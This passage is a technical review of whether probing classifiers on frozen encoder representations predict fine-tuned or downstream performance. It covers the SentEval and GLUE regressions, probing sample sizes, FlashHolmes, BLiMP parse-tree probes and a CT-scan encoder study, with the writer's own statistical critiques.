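Testing the formula on unseen model families would prevent it from relying on similarities between related models. The researcher would set aside RoBERTa and all its scrambled versions, use the other 19 models to choose the three configurations and fit the weights, then predict the scores of the six set aside, and repeat this for each of the other families. The test would be especially hard for QQP, because the remaining models mostly score near 0.80 and the formula would have to extrapolate to scores above 0.90 from probe accuracies alone.

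This is also the situation of a developer with a new encoder, who has no fine-tuned models from the same family to compare it with. A developer comparing checkpoints of a single encoder instead needs accurate predictions within a family. The 2022 design is closer to that use, although training on scrambled text is a poor imitation of ordinary training. Five families would give only five separate tests, one of them on a single model, so a convincing study would need many more encoders with different origins.

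Later work on predicting fine-tuned performance has used larger samples but has not filled this gap. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) uses 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter language model, each pre-trained differently, and tests how well indicators predict which of two variants will do better after fine-tuning. Predictions based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, were wrong for 69.4% of pairs on commonsense reasoning, which is worse than chance. A better indicator from the pre-training stage reduced this to 31.3%. The study improves on the 2022 design by testing its learned predictor on variants not used to train it, but all the variants have the same size and a common origin.

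*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) learns to predict fine-tuning performance from more than 1,300 runs, all on a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its predictor combines descriptions of the training data with measurements from a short trial run. The paper calls this trial run a probe, but it is unrelated to classifiers on frozen vectors. The predictor outperforms extrapolation from the early part of a run. Because every run uses the same model, the predictor can help decide which dataset and settings to use with that model, but not which of several encoders to fine-tune.

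## How many tasks and examples a probing suite needs

A probing suite takes less computing than fine-tuning only if it is small. Zhu and colleagues needed about 60 GPU-hours to encode all of SentEval, compared with 30 hours to fine-tune a model on the six GLUE tasks. Their probes used only a small part of SentEval, which takes 40 minutes to encode.

How many tasks and examples a researcher can leave out depends on the purpose. One task may be enough to detect a difference between two encoders if it has enough test sentences. Reproducing the full suite's ranking of many encoders takes nearly all the tasks, but few examples of each. The probes useful for forecasting a fine-tuned score are those whose accuracies rise and fall with that score across encoders, and these need not be the most accurate probes.

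### What there is to cut

A researcher can shrink a probing suite by using fewer tasks, layers, kinds of classifier or examples per class. Each SentEval task has its own sentences, so dropping a task or using fewer examples saves both encoding and training time. Probing fewer layers, or training one kind of classifier instead of seven, saves only training time, because the encoder still processes the same sentences and computes all its layers in one pass.

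Zhu and colleagues describe their 1,200 examples per class as around 1% of the data. In a two-class task, that is actually 2,400 of 120,000 sentences, or 2%, and the share is higher for tree depth, which has more classes.

### Detecting a difference between two encoders

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how much data is needed to compare two encoders reliably. The method starts from the gap in accuracy, *g*, found in a pilot study, such as one that probes both encoders on a few hundred sentences. If each probe's accuracy is within *g*/2 of the best that its kind of classifier could reach with unlimited data, the order of the two encoders cannot reverse.

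Learning theory supplies a bound on that distance. With *n* training examples, it is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2|F|/\delta)/n}$, except with probability δ. Here |*F*| is the number of different classifiers that training could produce. Setting the bound equal to *g*/2 and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{8 \ln(2|F|/\delta)}{g^2}$$

In one example, the researchers compared BERT with a copy they had trained for 200 steps on scrambled Wikipedia sentences, using a logistic regression probe on the bigram shift task. A pilot with 256 training and 64 test sentences showed a gap of 0.1313, or 13 points. The probe has 769 weights, each stored in 32 bits, and the researchers set |*F*| to 2³² × 769 and δ to 10⁻⁸. The logarithm is then 47.94, and the formula gives 22,263 training sentences. They split the data 4:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so the whole dataset would need about 33,400 sentences.

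To check such recommendations, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the sentences on which the two probes disagree. If *b* sentences are right only for the first probe and *c* only for the second, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For example, if *b* is 45 and *c* is 11 out of 256 sentences, the statistic is 20.6. The researchers drew many samples of test sentences and calculated the share of samples in which the difference was significant. This share is the statistical power, and they wanted it to be at least 0.8.

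For BERT and its scrambled copy, 1,024 training and 256 test sentences were enough, so the recommendation was about 22 times too large. Comparing BERT on the tense task with averaged GloVe vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, took 16,384 training sentences. The recommendations for this comparison ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million, depending on pilot size, and all exceed the 100,000 training sentences that SentEval has for tense.

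The method miscounts the possible classifiers. If each of 769 weights can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ combinations, far more than the 2³² × 769 that the method uses. With the correct count, the formula would require about 7.9 million training sentences in the first example. The figure of 22,263 is therefore a rule of thumb and lacks the guarantee that the bound is supposed to provide.

The pilot gap is also noisy. Zhu and colleagues average its absolute value over several runs, which gives a positive number even when the encoders are equally good. If two equally good probes disagree on a quarter of 64 test sentences, their scores will differ by about 5 points on average by chance. The gap between BERT and GloVe in the smallest pilot was 3.4 points, which is no evidence of a difference. Because the recommended *n* depends on the square of the gap *g*, an error in *g* changes it substantially.

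A standard sample-size formula for McNemar's test is more direct. If *d* is the share of sentences on which the probes disagree, the number of test sentences needed for a power of 0.8 is roughly

$$n_{\text{test}} = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

If the probes disagree on a quarter of the sentences, detecting a 13-point gap takes about 110 test sentences. Detecting a 3.55-point gap, which a larger pilot found between BERT and GloVe, takes about 1,550. Both figures are consistent with the simulations, where 256 test sentences were enough for the first comparison, while for the second 1,024 were too few and 4,096 were enough. The formula doesn't cover the training set, which must be large enough for the probes' accuracies to stabilize.

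No amount of data will help if there is no difference to find. The researchers compared logistic regression with a 20-unit network on the same BERT vectors for bigram shift, and their method recommended between 0.8 and 7.8 million training sentences. They still could not reliably tell the two classifiers apart with 16,384 test sentences, and they concluded that the recommendation was meaningless in this case.

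### Forecasting with a third of the examples

Forecasting uses differences among many encoders, so errors in the probe accuracies instead obscure the relationship between a probe and the fine-tuned score. Zhu and colleagues tested this by repeating their GLUE regressions with 400 examples per class instead of 1,200. The table gives the average RMSE reduction over the six GLUE tasks. The last column counts the tasks on which the reduction changed by more than the researchers' estimated uncertainty, which was 5 points with three predictors and 15 points with 12.

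| Predictors | 1,200 per class | 400 per class | GLUE tasks clearly worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object number, all layers | 43.33% | 55.72% | 0 / 1 |
| Subject number, all layers | 42.90% | 49.47% | 0 / 1 |
| Bigram shift, all layers | 41.49% | 39.80% | 1 / 0 |
| Coordination inversion, all layers | 40.67% | 21.56% | 3 / 0 |
| Tree depth, all layers | 38.56% | 35.62% | 2 / 1 |
| Semantic odd man out, all layers | 38.11% | 9.81% | 4 / 0 |
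| Tense, all layers | 37.56% | 37.11% | 0 / 0 |
| Best three configurations | 65.80% | 67.88% | 1 / 2 |

Of the 48 results, 11 got worse and five got better. Seven of the 11 that got worse were in semantic odd man out and coordination inversion. These tasks are hard, and the real differences between models on them are probably small, so sampling noise can hide those differences more easily.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a sixth of the examples are used for testing and accuracies are near 60%. A two-class task with 1,200 examples per class then has 400 test sentences, which gives each accuracy a standard error of 2.4 points. With 400 examples per class, there are only 133 test sentences and the standard error is 4.2 points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, this noise shrinks any correlation with fine-tuned scores to 77% of its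 true size for the larger task and 58% for the smaller one.

A smaller sample does not make a probe more informative, so the 12-point rise for object number is a sign of how much these averages can move by chance when there are only 25 models. Odd man out fell by 28 points, a larger change, but this too comes from a single new set of probes. On RTE, odd man out had reduced the error by 31%, but it now did worse than random numbers (−5%).

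The average for the best three configurations went up slightly, but a search over triples can find a close fit even among poor predictors. Almost all the best configurations changed. For QQP, tense at layer 3 and bigram shift at layers 4 and 8 replaced tree depth at layer 6 and tense at layers 8 and 12. A developer who wants to run only three probes on each new encoder therefore can't use this study to choose them.

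### Accurate probes and predictive probes

Zhu and colleagues also tried using one kind of classifier throughout, instead of the most accurate of seven for each configuration. The largest reduction on each GLUE task, from either a single probing task or the best three configurations, averaged 67.22% with the most accurate classifiers, 69.52% with a network of 20 hidden units, 68.99% with a random forest of 100 trees, and 62.15% with a single decision tree. On RTE, choosing by accuracy gave a reduction of 41.69%, smaller than with any of the seven fixed classifiers.

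One possible reason is that choosing the most accurate classifier for each encoder means that different encoders may be scored with different classifiers. If one is scored with a random forest and another with a logistic regression, part of the difference between their scores comes from the classifiers. The researchers recommend the 20-unit network and the 100-tree forest. The evidence for these two is weak, since their lead of about two points is within the estimated uncertainty and comes from the same 25 models. Using the same classifier for every encoder is still sensible, and it takes much less computation than training seven.

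The most accurate layer may not be the most predictive one either. Suppose three encoders have fine-tuned scores of 70, 75 and 82. Tense probes reach 90%, 91% and 90% at layer 8, and 60%, 65% and 72% at layer 1. Layer 8 contains more accessible information about tense, but its accuracies barely differ between the encoders and do not follow the fine-tuned scores. Layer 1 predicts the scores perfectly, because each is ten points above the probe's accuracy. In a regression with one predictor, the error on the fitted models is

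$$\text{RMSE} = s_A\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where $s_A$ is the standard deviation of the fine-tuned scores and *r* is their correlation with the probe accuracies. A layer's average accuracy does not appear in the formula.

In the GLUE study's analysis of variance, probe accuracy on tree depth and on object number at layer 1 each explained a significant part of the variation on all six GLUE tasks. The first layer of a 12-layer encoder probably doesn't hold the most usable information about a sentence's parse tree. By then the first token's vector has been through only one layer, so its probe accuracy may mostly reflect the encoder's design. If so, layer 1 accuracy would be predictive because it differs between model families, and the forecast might fail for an encoder from a new family.

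### Preserving the suite's ranking

When the goal is to rank models, it is usually safer to drop examples than tasks. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, using the scores of 37 models on HELM, a benchmark with 16 core scenarios, most of them question answering, summarisation or classification. They drew 1,000 random selections of scenarios, with repetition, and did the same with examples. The ranking depended heavily on which scenarios were selected and very little on which examples were. A tenth of the examples gave nearly the same ranking as the full benchmark.

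The reason is that extra examples reduce only one of two kinds of error. Suppose one encoder's lead over another varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two probes disagree on a quarter of the sentences, so that the difference on a single sentence has a standard deviation of about 50 points. For *T* tasks with *m* test sentences each, the standard error of the average lead is

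$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{T} + \frac{50^2}{T\,m}}$$

Ten tasks with 10,000 sentences each give a standard error of 1.59 points. Cutting each task to 1,000 sentences raises it only to 1.66, but using only one task with 10,000 sentences raises it to 5.02. The calculation treats the tasks as a sample of those a suite could have included. A researcher who cares about one property should keep the task that tests it.

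FlashHolmes applies this principle to linguistic probes. It is a shortened version of *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 208 probing datasets. Running the full benchmark on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six GPU-days for encoding and two more days for the probes. FlashHolmes keeps one training example in 32 and leaves out 18 datasets whose licences restrict access. Waldis and colleagues report that it needs about 3% of the full benchmark's computation. That figure can only be right if the validation and test sets are also cut or are not counted. They make up 30% of the data under Holmes's default split, so cutting only the training examples would leave about a third of the text to encode.

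The researchers measured agreement by rank resolution, the maximum number of places, at 95% confidence, by which a model's rank differs between the short and full versions. It was about 1.5 places for FlashHolmes among 59 models. Keeping half the training examples gave a resolution of 0.9 places, and keeping one in 512 gave 2.6. Most of the data therefore adds little to the ranking, though an error of one or two places matters to a developer choosing between models ranked next to each other. More examples may not settle such cases, since Perlitz and colleagues found that adjacent models on HELM often changed places even with as many examples as the full benchmark has. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to keep the average risk of a reversal below 5%.

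### Choices that reorder the encoders

The way a short suite's probes are trained can also change how it ranks encoders. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) ran nine English probing tasks on seven sentence encoders, including averaged word vectors, InferSent and BERT. They used four kinds of classifier and six training-set sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples, and correlated the encoders' scores between settings.

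When only the training size changed, the average correlation was between 0.81 and 0.85 for logistic regression, a multi-layer perceptron and a random forest, and 0.67 for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the dimensions of a vector as independent. For some pairs of sizes, it was only 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.29 for naive Bayes. Changing the classifier mattered more. Logistic regression and the perceptron agreed well (0.79), and each agreed moderately with the random forest (0.63 to 0.64), but their average correlation with naive Bayes was only about 0.2. These averages understate the agreement somewhat, because the researchers counted any correlation with a *p*-value above 0.2 as zero, which with seven encoders means any correlation below about 0.55.

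Encoder rankings from 100,000 examples, SentEval's standard size, were among the least stable, along with those from 2,000. Rankings from 10,000 and 20,000 examples agreed best with those from the other sizes. This is partly due to the design, since the largest and smallest sizes are furthest from the others, and it doesn't show that a ranking from 100,000 examples is less accurate. Eger and colleagues warn against treating the settings that agree most as the true ones. They chose logistic regression with 10,000 examples, which came closest to the consensus ranking.

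Class balance also matters. On four two-class tasks, the researchers made one class five or ten times as large as the other and compared the results with those from balanced data. The correlation was typically 0.6 to 0.8 for bigram shift and subject–verb agreement, but zero for subject number and passive detection. A researcher who shrinks a dataset should therefore sample each class separately.

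### A preserved ranking and downstream results

A short suite that reproduces the full ranking exactly will also reproduce its mistakes about downstream tasks. Waldis and colleagues compared the Holmes rankings with those of OpenLLM, a leaderboard on which language models solve tasks by producing text. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.78 for the reasoning probes, 0.65 for morphology, and between 0.55 and 0.58 for syntax, semantics and discourse. At 0.55, the rankings disagree on more than one pair in five. OpenLLM involves no fine-tuning, so agreement with fine-tuned scores could be higher or lower.

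FlashHolmes scores can also fall while another measure stays about the same. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, compressed language models by storing their weights less precisely or removing some weights. The compressed models did worse on the discourse, syntax and morphology probes, but with most compression methods their vectors predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories about as well as before.

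The link between probes and downstream tasks may depend on the language. Eger and colleagues correlated probe scores with results in argument mining, sentiment analysis and question classification, using frozen vectors in English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian. Subject–verb agreement, which SentEval does not include, was the best predictor overall, with a positive correlation in seven of the 12 combinations of language and task. It correlated with sentiment and question classification in every language except English. Each of these correlations is uncertain because the study used only seven encoders, but a researcher who chose probing tasks by their English results could have dropped the one that was most useful in the other languages.

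## Other comparisons of probe scores and task results across models

Other studies besides the GLUE regression have compared probe scores with task results across a group of models, and their correlations range from clearly negative to 0.97. The highest correlations come from probes trained to predict the same quantity as the full system, using vectors that stay fixed during further training. General linguistic probes have done much worse. In a 2025 comparison of 32 language models, probes for sentence structure explained at most about 5% of the differences in how well the models recognise grammatical sentences.

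### SentEval's probing tasks against its transfer tasks

Conneau and colleagues published SentEval's probing tasks in 2018 and checked how probing scores relate to scores on SentEval's transfer tasks. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each probing task and each transfer task, using more than 40 sets of sentence vectors. This correlation is 1 if the encoders rank in the same order on both tasks, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

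Word content, the task that needs no linguistic knowledge, was the best predictor of transfer task results, followed by semantic odd man out and coordination inversion. Sentence length correlated negatively with results on most transfer tasks, and top constituents and the two number tasks correlated negatively with results on several sentiment and similarity tasks. Choosing an encoder for its high subject number score would therefore have tended to produce worse results on those tasks. An average over all ten probing tasks combines scores that correlate positively with transfer results and scores that correlate negatively.

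The same recurrent network was trained in two versions, one to translate English into German and the other to judge inference from one sentence to another. With max pooling, the translation version scored 4 to 12 points higher on nine of the ten probing tasks. The inference version led only on word content, by 87.3% to 56.0%, yet inference training gave the best results on the transfer tasks. The researchers suggest that inference training preserves shallow word features, and that the transfer tasks of the time depended more on these than on richer linguistic information.

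Both sets of scores come from small classifiers on the same frozen vectors, so we cannot infer from their correlations what would happen after fine-tuning. All the encoders predate BERT. Many share a design or a training task, so the 40 sets of vectors amount to fewer than 40 independent cases.

### Translation quality and the usefulness of sentence vectors

The same study also tracked probe accuracy and BLEU scores as each translation network trained. BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU scores kept rising, while most probe accuracies levelled off early and accuracy on sentence length fell. The French and Finnish networks had very similar probing curves, although the French one translated consistently better. A developer could not have used the probes to identify the better translator or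 to decide when to stop training.

Cífka and Bojar (2018) tested whether better translation systems produce more useful sentence vectors. In *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, they compared BLEU with SentEval's transfer tasks rather than its probing tasks. Modern translation systems have no single vector for the sentence, because attention lets the decoder use the encoder's states for every source word, so they built variants that do have one. In their main design, several attention heads each compute a weighted average of the encoder's states, and the averages together form the sentence vector.

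One study trained translation systems from English into Czech and German and scored their frozen sentence vectors on ten classification tasks, seven similarity tasks and several tests of whether paraphrases have similar vectors. For the Czech systems, the correlation between BLEU and these measures averaged −0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across measures. The German systems showed a weaker negative pattern. Among the Czech systems that have a sentence vector, the one with the highest BLEU (18.4) had the lowest average classification accuracy (70.0%). A system with a BLEU of 5.4 reached 73.0%.

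Only nine Czech systems have a sentence vector, and their published scores give a correlation of −0.51 between BLEU and average classification accuracy. This is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation beyond ±0.67 for nine independent cases. The number of attention heads may explain much of the pattern. With more heads, BLEU went up (a correlation of 0.87 for Czech) and the quality of the sentence vectors went down (−0.81 on average). Cífka and Bojar noticed that the heads split a sentence into stretches of roughly equal length. If two paraphrases have the same phrase in different places, it ends up in different parts of the vector, which makes the paraphrases look less alike without harming the translation.

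The transfer and paraphrase measures mostly agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.78 for the Czech systems. These measures all use the frozen sentence vector, while BLEU depends on the whole network. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them predicts how well a complete system will perform.

### Probing after intermediate training

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, used fine-tuned scores as the outcome. They fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on one of 11 intermediate tasks, such as question answering or inference. They then fine-tuned copies of each resulting model on ten target tasks, eight of them from SuperGLUE, and on 25 probing tasks. There were 110 pairs of intermediate and target tasks. With three repetitions and a baseline that skipped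 the intermediate step, they had 36 models to fine-tune on the 35 target and probing tasks, which produced 1,260 scores.

The 25 probing tasks are ten from SentEval, ten edge-probing tasks and five tests of grammatical acceptability. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on each task instead of training a classifier on frozen vectors. The scores therefore measure how well a model can learn a property with further training, which its vectors may not have held beforehand.

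Only some of the 25 probing tasks correlated with performance on the target tasks. Among SentEval's tasks, bigram shift, semantic odd man out and coordination inversion did, and the other seven mostly did not. Among the edge-probing tasks, coreference, semantic role properties and the classification of relations between entities had the strongest correlations. CoLA was the only acceptability test with much of a correlation.

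The three successful SentEval tasks all test whether a model can detect that a sentence has been altered, by swapping words, replacing a word or reversing clauses. They resemble RoBERTa's pre-training, in which the model restores masked words. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that some intermediate tasks made the model forget part of what it had learned in pre-training, which would lower both probing and target scores. The correlations for odd man out and coordination inversion came almost entirely from models that intermediate training had harmed. Three intermediate tasks lowered the average target score by 7 to 10 points, while the best raised it by 2.6. The probing scores were thus useful for identifying damaged models but were little help in choosing among good ones. The GLUE regression has a similar weakness, since training on scrambled text had damaged 20 of its 25 models.

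Intermediate training sometimes lowered probe scores drastically. Without it, RoBERTa reached 99.8% on word content. After training on QQP or on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, its average over three runs was about 33 points lower, as would happen if one of the three runs failed completely. After training on QQP, part-of-speech tagging fell from 98.1% to below 1%. The researchers kept failed runs in the analysis. A rank correlation limits the influence of extreme values, but a model that fails on both the probes and the target tasks still affects the correlation by ranking last on both.

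Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the seven SentEval tasks without a correlation had scores that varied too little between models. This cannot be the whole reason, because small differences are enough for a correlation if they are real and run in the same direction as the outcome. Bigram shift correlated with the targets even though its averages varied by only 0.6 points across the intermediate tasks, less than those for tense (1.5) or subject number (1.0).

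### Parse-tree probes and grammatical judgements

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied a larger and more varied group of models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. Their 32 models had 14 million to 8 billion weights and included 21 decoders (which predict each word from the words before it), seven encoders and four models that combine an encoder with a decoder. The researchers asked whether models whose vectors reveal more about sentence structure also do better on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

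For this outcome, a decoder's score comes directly from the probabilities it assigns to the words. For encoders, the researchers mask each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the original words. Neither method involves fine-tuning, so the result does not bear directly on the claim that probe scores predict fine-tuned scores. But the predictor and the outcome both concern English grammar, so a relation should be easier to find here than between, say, tree depth and duplicate-question detection.

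Their probes recover dependency trees, which link each word to the word that it depends on. In "The dogs near the gate bark", *dogs* depends directly on *bark*, *gate* on *dogs*, and *near* on *gate*, so *near* is three links away from *bark*. The structural probe learns a matrix *B* that turns such distances into geometry. For words *i* and *j* with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ and a tree distance of $d_{ij}$, training aims for

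$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

The predicted distances then yield a tree, and the score is the share of correct links in it. The example has five links, so a tree with four right scores 80%. An orthogonal version of the probe replaces the matrix with a rotation and a rescaling of each dimension. The head-word probe instead picks the word each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of the link right.

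The researchers trained the probes on 39,831 newspaper sentences and chose each model's layer by its accuracy on other newspaper sentences. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They did not use BLiMP scores to choose the layer, so this study avoids the search problem that affects the best-triple results for GLUE.

They also trained a control probe, because a model with generally better vectors might do well on both the tree probes and BLiMP without any special link between the two. The control probe predicts the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which ignore context, and compares only words with the same part of speech. This task requires information about word meaning but not sentence structure. If the control probe's scores predicted BLiMP results as well as the tree probes' scores did, a link between the tree probes and BLiMP would provide little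 evidence about syntax.

Each regression in the table has one predictor. Adjusted R² is the share of variance in BLiMP scores that the probe explains, corrected for the number of predictors. This correction can make the value negative.

| Probe | Slope | *p*-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
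| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

Models with ten more points of tree accuracy scored 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average (slope 0.133), but the relationship was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.117). The control probe at the head-word probe's layers was the only significant predictor of the overall score. This probe is unrelated to syntax, and it explained little of the variation in scores.

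A non-significant slope doesn't prove that there is no relation. The figures for the structural probe imply a correlation of 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. A study with 32 independent models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.48, and it would need nearly 100 models to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.28. The results rule out a relation strong enough to rank models reliably by tree accuracy, at least for a group as mixed as this one, but they are compatible with a moderate relation.

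### The exception of anaphor agreement

The researchers also divided BLiMP into 13 grammatical phenomena and repeated the regression for each, correcting for the number of tests. The results were significant only for anaphor agreement, which concerns pairs such as "The girls hurt themselves" and "The girls hurt herself". The slope was 0.165 for the structural probe (corrected *p* = 0.019, adjusted R² 0.268) and 0.173 for the orthogonal version (*p* = 0.002, adjusted R² 0.364). The head-word probe showed no relation.

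Agarwal and colleagues consider the result probably spurious, mainly because the control probe, which contains no information about sentence structure, significantly predicted scores on irregular verb forms (*p* = 0.009, adjusted R² 0.299). A tree probe could likewise predict scores on one phenomenon out of 13 by chance.

That is a good reason for caution, but some results suggest there may be a real relation for this part of grammar. Adding the control to the anaphor regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168, so whatever the control measures does not explain this link. Binding, which also concerns what words like *themselves* may refer to, came close to significance with all three tree probes (corrected *p* between 0.06 and 0.11). Such a relation would still be of little use for prediction in general, because subject–verb agreement, where the model must find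 the right noun for the verb, had a slightly negative slope with every tree probe.

### Mismatches within a single model

A comparison across models can miss a relation within each model, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences. For four difficult BLiMP sets, they identified the one link in the syntax tree that should determine the model's choice. In "The dogs near the gate bark", this is the link between *dogs* and *bark*. A model that connects the verb with *gate* instead might choose "barks". They then checked whether the structural probe found the link in the same sentences where the model chose correctly.

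In three of the four sets, the two outcomes differed in about 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated coin flips would differ 50% of the time. However, these percentages also depend on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If a probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model passes 50% of the pairs, the outcomes must differ in at least 40% of cases, however closely they are connected. Calculating the correlation between the two outcomes separately for each model would have avoided this problem.

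In a further test on whole trees, the researchers compared each model's average tree accuracy on the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong, separately for each of the 67 sets. In 41 sets, none of the 32 models had significantly more accurate trees for the pairs it got right, and only eight sets had at least five models that did. Tree accuracy may not vary much within a set, because the sentences share a template and therefore much of their structure. Even so, if the models' grammatical choices depended strongly on the trees that the probe recovers, the difference should have appeared more often.

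### Whether a narrow spread of BLiMP scores hid a relation

Most of the 32 models do well on BLiMP, and Agarwal and colleagues say the scores are too close together for the head-word probe to predict them. A narrow spread of scores can weaken a correlation.

Measurement noise is not a serious problem here, though it matters more when the real differences are small. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, so an overall score near 80% has a sampling error of only about 0.15 points, and a one-point difference between two models is real.

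The other is restriction of range. Suppose the correlation is *r* in a wide population of models, and a study includes only models whose scores spread over a fraction *u* of the original standard deviation. The correlation among them is then approximately

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With a true correlation of 0.5 and half the spread, *r′* is 0.28, the same as the value for the structural probe. So a moderate correlation across all language models, including poor ones, could be this low among mostly good ones. The restricted figure is the relevant one for developers, because they don't need a probe to reject very poor models.

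Results on the difficult sets suggest that this is not the full explanation. Models differed widely there, both in how often the probe found the decisive link and in how often they chose correctly, but the two rates still did not correspond.

The mixture of models could also have hidden a relation. In a decoder, the vector of an early word contains no information about later words, which makes some links between words harder for a probe to recover but does not harm the model's estimate of the whole sentence's probability. Such differences add noise because the regression has no term for the type of model. Three of the seven encoders are also ELECTRA discriminators, which are trained to spot replaced words. They do not output word probabilities in the usual way, and the paper does not explain how their BLiMP scores were computed. Three unreliable points out of 32 can noticeably change the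 slope.

### Probes matched to what the model must report

The strongest positive result comes from *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems that write reports and answer questions about three-dimensional CT scans. In these systems, an image encoder turns the scan into a series of vectors, and a small network passes these to a language model, which writes the text. The researchers wanted to choose the best image encoder without training a full system for each candidate.

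One study compared nine variants of pre-trained encoders on a collection of chest scans. To make the comparison specific, it introduced about 1.9 million multiple-choice questions, many with answers measured from the scans, such as whether the heart is small, medium or large relative to the lungs. The measured questions cover size, density, location and texture. The study scored a fifth category, disease, through the written reports.

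For each category, they trained a probe on the encoder's vectors to predict the measurement that the questions are based on. A density probe, for example, predicts the average density of the lungs in the scan, and the full system answers density questions by saying whether that value is low, moderate or high. Conneau and colleagues' transfer tasks are not based on the properties their probes predict.

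With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the rank correlation between probe scores and the scores of the trained systems was 0.93 for size, density and texture and 0.97 for location. For written reports, it was 0.90 with a measure of correctly reported diseases and 0.97 with GREEN, a score from a language model that counts clinical errors. The correlations mostly remained high with other language models, and the one for reported diseases was between 0.83 and 0.93 across four of them. The lowest values were 0.70 for location with MedGemma and 0.50 for GREEN with Gemma-3-27B, which tended to add conversational preambles to its reports.

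Training a probe took 14 to 49 seconds on one GPU, while training and evaluating a full system for the same encoders took 6.6 to 14.9 hours per task, roughly 500 to 2,800 times as long. In the GLUE study, probing used about a fortieth of the GPU time of fine-tuning.

However, the full training fine-tunes the language model through a set of small add-on matrices and adjusts the connecting network, but it leaves the encoder unchanged. The probe and the trained system therefore use exactly the same vectors. This is closer to SentEval's frozen-feature tests than to fine-tuning BERT, which changes the vectors that the probe measured.

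### Probes that keep track of position

Location was an exception. Liang and colleagues tried 13 versions of the probe, which differ in how they combine an encoder's vectors into one. For location, the rank correlation was near zero with every version that ignores the order of the vectors, such as those that average them or take the maximum in each dimension. It was 0.96 with a version that attaches a position to each vector.

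The probe probably failed because it averaged the vectors. If each vector describes one region of the chest, the average stays the same when two regions trade places, so the probe can detect that a heart is present but not which side it is on. The vectors still contained the information the full system needed, and the language model can use it because it receives them in order.

For the other four categories, the correlation was at least 0.57 in every version. The researchers take this as a sign that the choice hardly matters. But 0.57 is much lower than 0.93, and it would not be significant with nine cases, where the threshold for a rank correlation is about 0.7.

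### How far the imaging result extends

The nine variants are a small sample, and they are not independent because they come from only five separately trained encoders. Three encoders appear twice, with two ways of condensing their output, and one variant combines two of the other encoders. Even if all nine were independent, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 0.98.

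Choosing the variant with the highest probe score gave the best available result in three of the five categories and at least 95% of the best in the other two. The advantage over a random choice varied by category. On size questions, the nine systems scored between 66% and 82%, with an average of 77%, so a random choice would give 93% of the best result on average. For reported diseases, a random choice would give about 85%, so the probe was more useful there.

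The researchers also checked whether the trained systems use the scans. They replaced each scan's vectors with random noise or with the vectors of another patient's scan. The score for reported diseases fell from 0.42 to 0.20 with noise and to 0.28 with another patient's scan. Two common measures of word overlap hardly changed when the report came from another patient's scan. These measures also varied little between encoders, and the probes predicted them less well, with rank correlations of about 0.6, because a system can earn these scores without using the encoder's output.

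Liang and colleagues tested only four variants on a second collection, of abdominal scans, which was too few for a useful correlation. The probes predicted the order of the density results fairly well. Size scores with Llama were all between 77% and 79%, so there was little variation to predict. The probes predicted the location results poorly. Probe scores for location ranged from 0.60 to 0.78, but all four systems with Llama answered 34% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing. With MedGemma, the variant that the probe ranked first reached 36%, while the one it ranked second reached 78%. The vectors of both variants held information about location, but the system trained on the first did not learn to use it.

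### What separates the high correlations from the low ones

The imaging study differs most obviously from the linguistic ones in how closely its probes match its outcomes. A lung density probe and a lung density question depend on the same underlying number. The linguistic studies use "syntax" for both a tree probe and a BLiMP score, although recovering a whole tree is a different task from preferring one verb form over another.

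Yet matching the probe to the task explains less of the imaging result than it seems to. Across the nine variants, the probe scores for disease, density and texture had pairwise rank correlations above 0.98, so a density probe would have ranked the encoders for disease almost as well as the disease probe did. For these three categories, the probe scores mainly reflected general differences in encoder quality. Matching was essential only for location, whose probe scores correlated at −0.02 with those for size and 0.40 with those for disease.

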